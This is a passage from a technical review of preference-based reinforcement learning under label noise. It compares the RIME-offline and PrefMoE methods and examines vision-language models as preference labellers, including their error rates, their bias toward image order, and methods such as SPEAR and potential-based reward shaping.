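| Robot arm (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The paper prints 84.3 as PrefMoE's locomotion average, but its six scores average 83.5.

RIME-offline beat the plain model in locomotion and in the mazes but not on the robot arm, where it scored lower on three of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the robot-arm labels were mostly consistent and that the filter dropped labels on ambiguous pairs, such as clips near a transition between phases of the task. Dropping these labels would shrink the dataset without removing errors. This explanation is plausible because a loss-based filter can't distinguish an ambiguous pair from a wrong label, but Yuan and colleagues don't show which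 labels the filter dropped. They also say that the filter hurt performance on most of the expert locomotion datasets, but in their results RIME-offline was level with the plain model on two of the three and ten points ahead on the third.

RIME-offline is also a long way from the original:

- It learns from 2,000 fixed pairs of 200-step clips, whereas RIME collects new labels as the agent improves.
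- It has no exploration phase, and its description includes no warm start, although the original RIME did much worse on Walker without one.
- It may train for 10,000 passes over the data, compared with 150 to 200 in a Walker run, and then keeps the version with the lowest loss on held-out labels. The plain model has the same safeguard, which probably stops it from memorising many wrong labels and leaves the filter less to do.

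In the description, the program also excludes labels *below* the threshold, whereas RIME excludes those above it. A filter that worked this way would drop the labels that fit best. The wording is probably a mistake, because RIME-offline performed well when Yuan and colleagues added artificial errors.

### Several experts instead of a filter

PrefMoE is a mixture of experts, a network that contains several smaller networks and decides how much to use each one. Two shared encoders first process the sequence of states and the sequence of actions. Four experts then combine the two sequences in different ways, and each predicts a reward for every step. A small gating network looks at the whole clip σ and gives each expert k a weight $g_k(\sigma)$, with the weights adding up to 1. The final reward is the weighted average

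$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat r^k_t(\sigma)$$

The network trains on all the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. A small penalty keeps the average weight of each expert near a quarter, because otherwise one expert soon gets all the weight. On Hopper, one expert seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in moving forward.

The gating network doesn't take the annotator's identity as input, so if half the annotators prefer clip A to clip B and half prefer B, the model still has to predict 0.5 for that pair. The model's experts can help only when annotators judge different kinds of clip by different standards.

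Most of PrefMoE's lead over RIME-offline comes from its transformer, which processes the steps as a sequence, while the plain model and RIME-offline score each step separately. Switching to the transformer added 17 points in locomotion, and going from one expert to four added about 6. Nobody has tested RIME's filter on a transformer reward model, so these results don't show whether experts work better than filtering.

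Yuan and colleagues then reversed a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the locomotion labels at random. For every additional 10%, the single transformer lost 6.8 points on average, PrefMoE 3.4 and RIME-offline 2.5. At 30%, PrefMoE still led with about 74, and RIME-offline, at 59.8, had overtaken the single transformer, at 57.0. RIME-offline was therefore the most stable of the three against uniform errors, even though its filter had brought no gain on the robot arm's human labels.

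In another test, they kept the number of comparisons the same but drew them from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. As the pool grew, PrefMoE's score hardly changed, while the single transformer's fell sharply and RIME-offline's also dropped. If annotators differed only through random mistakes, the size of the pool should make little difference. The result suggests the annotators had different standards, although a larger pool may also have included more careless workers.

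### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it can label comparisons without a person. Most of the work here follows RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that gives the model two images of the agent and a description of the goal, and prompts it to choose the image closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F discards the pair if the model's output indicates no difference.

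*TREND* used Gemini 1.5 Flash as a teacher and found that 36.4% of its labels on Drawer Open were wrong. With these labels, RL-VLM-F succeeded about 20% of the time, or about 40% with one expert demonstration added. TREND reached about 90%, which is more fairly compared with the 40% because TREND also uses demonstrations. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both methods performed poorly. If half the labels were wrong and the errors were uniform, no filter could have recovered the task from them.

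*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* compared labels from three sizes of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters) with simulated labels that had uniform errors at the same rate. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and returns closer to zero are better. In Soccer, a robot arm moves a ball into a goal.

| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with VLM labels | Return with uniform errors |
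|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the agent still learned CartPole from the smallest model's labels even though nearly half of them were wrong, while uniform errors at the same rate led to complete failure. The paper explains that most of the VLM's errors fell on pairs of similar images, such as two in which the pole leans equally far to opposite sides, so the labels on clearly different images were mostly right and were enough to learn from.

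The other rows don't support a general rule that VLM errors are milder. Uniform errors led to a higher return in four of the six comparisons, and the agent never solved Soccer with either kind of teacher. The two larger models also had only one run each. Some Soccer errors were unrelated to similarity. In one image, the ball was already in the goal, but the VLM described it as out of view.

### Error rates in 2026

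VLMs have improved since these tests, but their error rates vary widely with the model, the task and the prompt. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was over 70% accurate on every task, and GPT-4.1-nano did worse on most of them. Some small open models did well on particular tasks. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, was 90% accurate on two Minecraft tasks.

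*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports much higher error rates with small models. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, mislabelled 41% to 52% of pairs on four Meta-World tasks. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, mislabelled 25% to 40% on three tasks in a simulated kitchen. These figures exclude pairs where the model reported no preference. Some of the errors may again reflect a different standard. For example, if the robot has let go of a handle in one image but the door is open wider in the other, either image could reasonably count as better.

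Much of Ovis2's error came from the order of the images. Müller and Kudenko submitted every pair in both orders, and the model chose the second image 81% to 94% of the time. When the order is random, an answer that depends only on order is wrong half the time, whether or not the better image is obvious. This part of a VLM's error is therefore uniform noise, unlike its mistakes on similar images.

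The published counts also suggest keeping only consistent answers, where the model prefers the same image in both orders. On the window-opening task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times in 10,000 answers. A consistent pair needs one choice of the first image and one of the second, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, or 13%, were consistent. When Ovis2 contradicted itself, one of its two answers was right, so the overall accuracy of 55% implies that about 90% or more of the consistent answers were right. Keeping only those would remove most of the errors, but also most of the labels. This probably wouldn't work on Drawer Open, where the accuracy of 48% suggests that the consistent answers were wrong more often than right.

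Better prompts reduce the problem. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw the same order bias with RL-VLM-F's prompt, and the models also confused details of the two images. Their prompt tells the model to describe each image separately before comparing them, and encourages it to give no answer when unsure. They tested five open models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL families on pairs of frames from successful demonstrations. The table shows the average results by the number of frames between the two images.

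| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

Vision-language models behave like a mixture of B-Pref's teachers. Like Stoc, they make most of their errors on pairs of segments that are close in quality. They also give no label for many of these pairs, whereas Skip leaves a pair unlabeled only when both segments are poor.

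Overall, the models gave wrong answers about 8% of the time (92.3% accuracy). The error rate would probably be higher in real training, because the test frames came from demonstrations that progress steadily towards the goal, whereas an untrained agent produces many images with no clear progress. The figure also covers only four tasks. But all the models in these 2026 studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

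### Learning despite a VLM's errors

Müller and Kudenko don't try to correct the labels. Instead, they limit the harm that errors can do. Their agent receives a true reward for completing the task, and the preference model provides only a hint. The model's prediction becomes a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising each state is, and every step earns an additional reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

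where s′ is the next state. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. The last is zero by definition and the agent can't change the first. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best.

To test this, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a simulated teacher on a door-opening task and varied its accuracy. Learning sped up noticeably once 60% of the labels were correct, and agents still learned the task when every label was wrong. However, the method needs a true signal of success, and PbRL is often meant to work without one.

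Wu and colleagues have no such signal and try to avoid bad questions. Their method, SPEAR, trains a small network to predict the probability that the VLM will answer a given pair, multiplies it by the expected information from the label, and selects the pairs with the highest scores. A reward function written by the VLM guides early exploration until the preference model takes over. On six Meta-World tasks, with the same VLM as teacher, SPEAR succeeded 89% of the time and RL-VLM-F 65%. PEBBLE reached 51% with an error-free simulated teacher, so accurate labels were not enough on these tasks. SPEAR also learned three tasks on a real robot arm with 500 to 720 comparisons each.

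For their other experiments, Wu and colleagues built a simulated teacher from the measured behaviour of the five VLMs. The probability that it declines to answer or gives a wrong label depends on the gap in true reward between the two clips, which is a rough stand-in for how different they look. With this teacher, choosing pairs at random led to 14% success on Drawer Open, and choosing those the reward model was least certain about led to 21%. Choosing pairs the teacher was likely to answer led to 70%, and combining this criterion with the reward model's uncertainty led to 81%.
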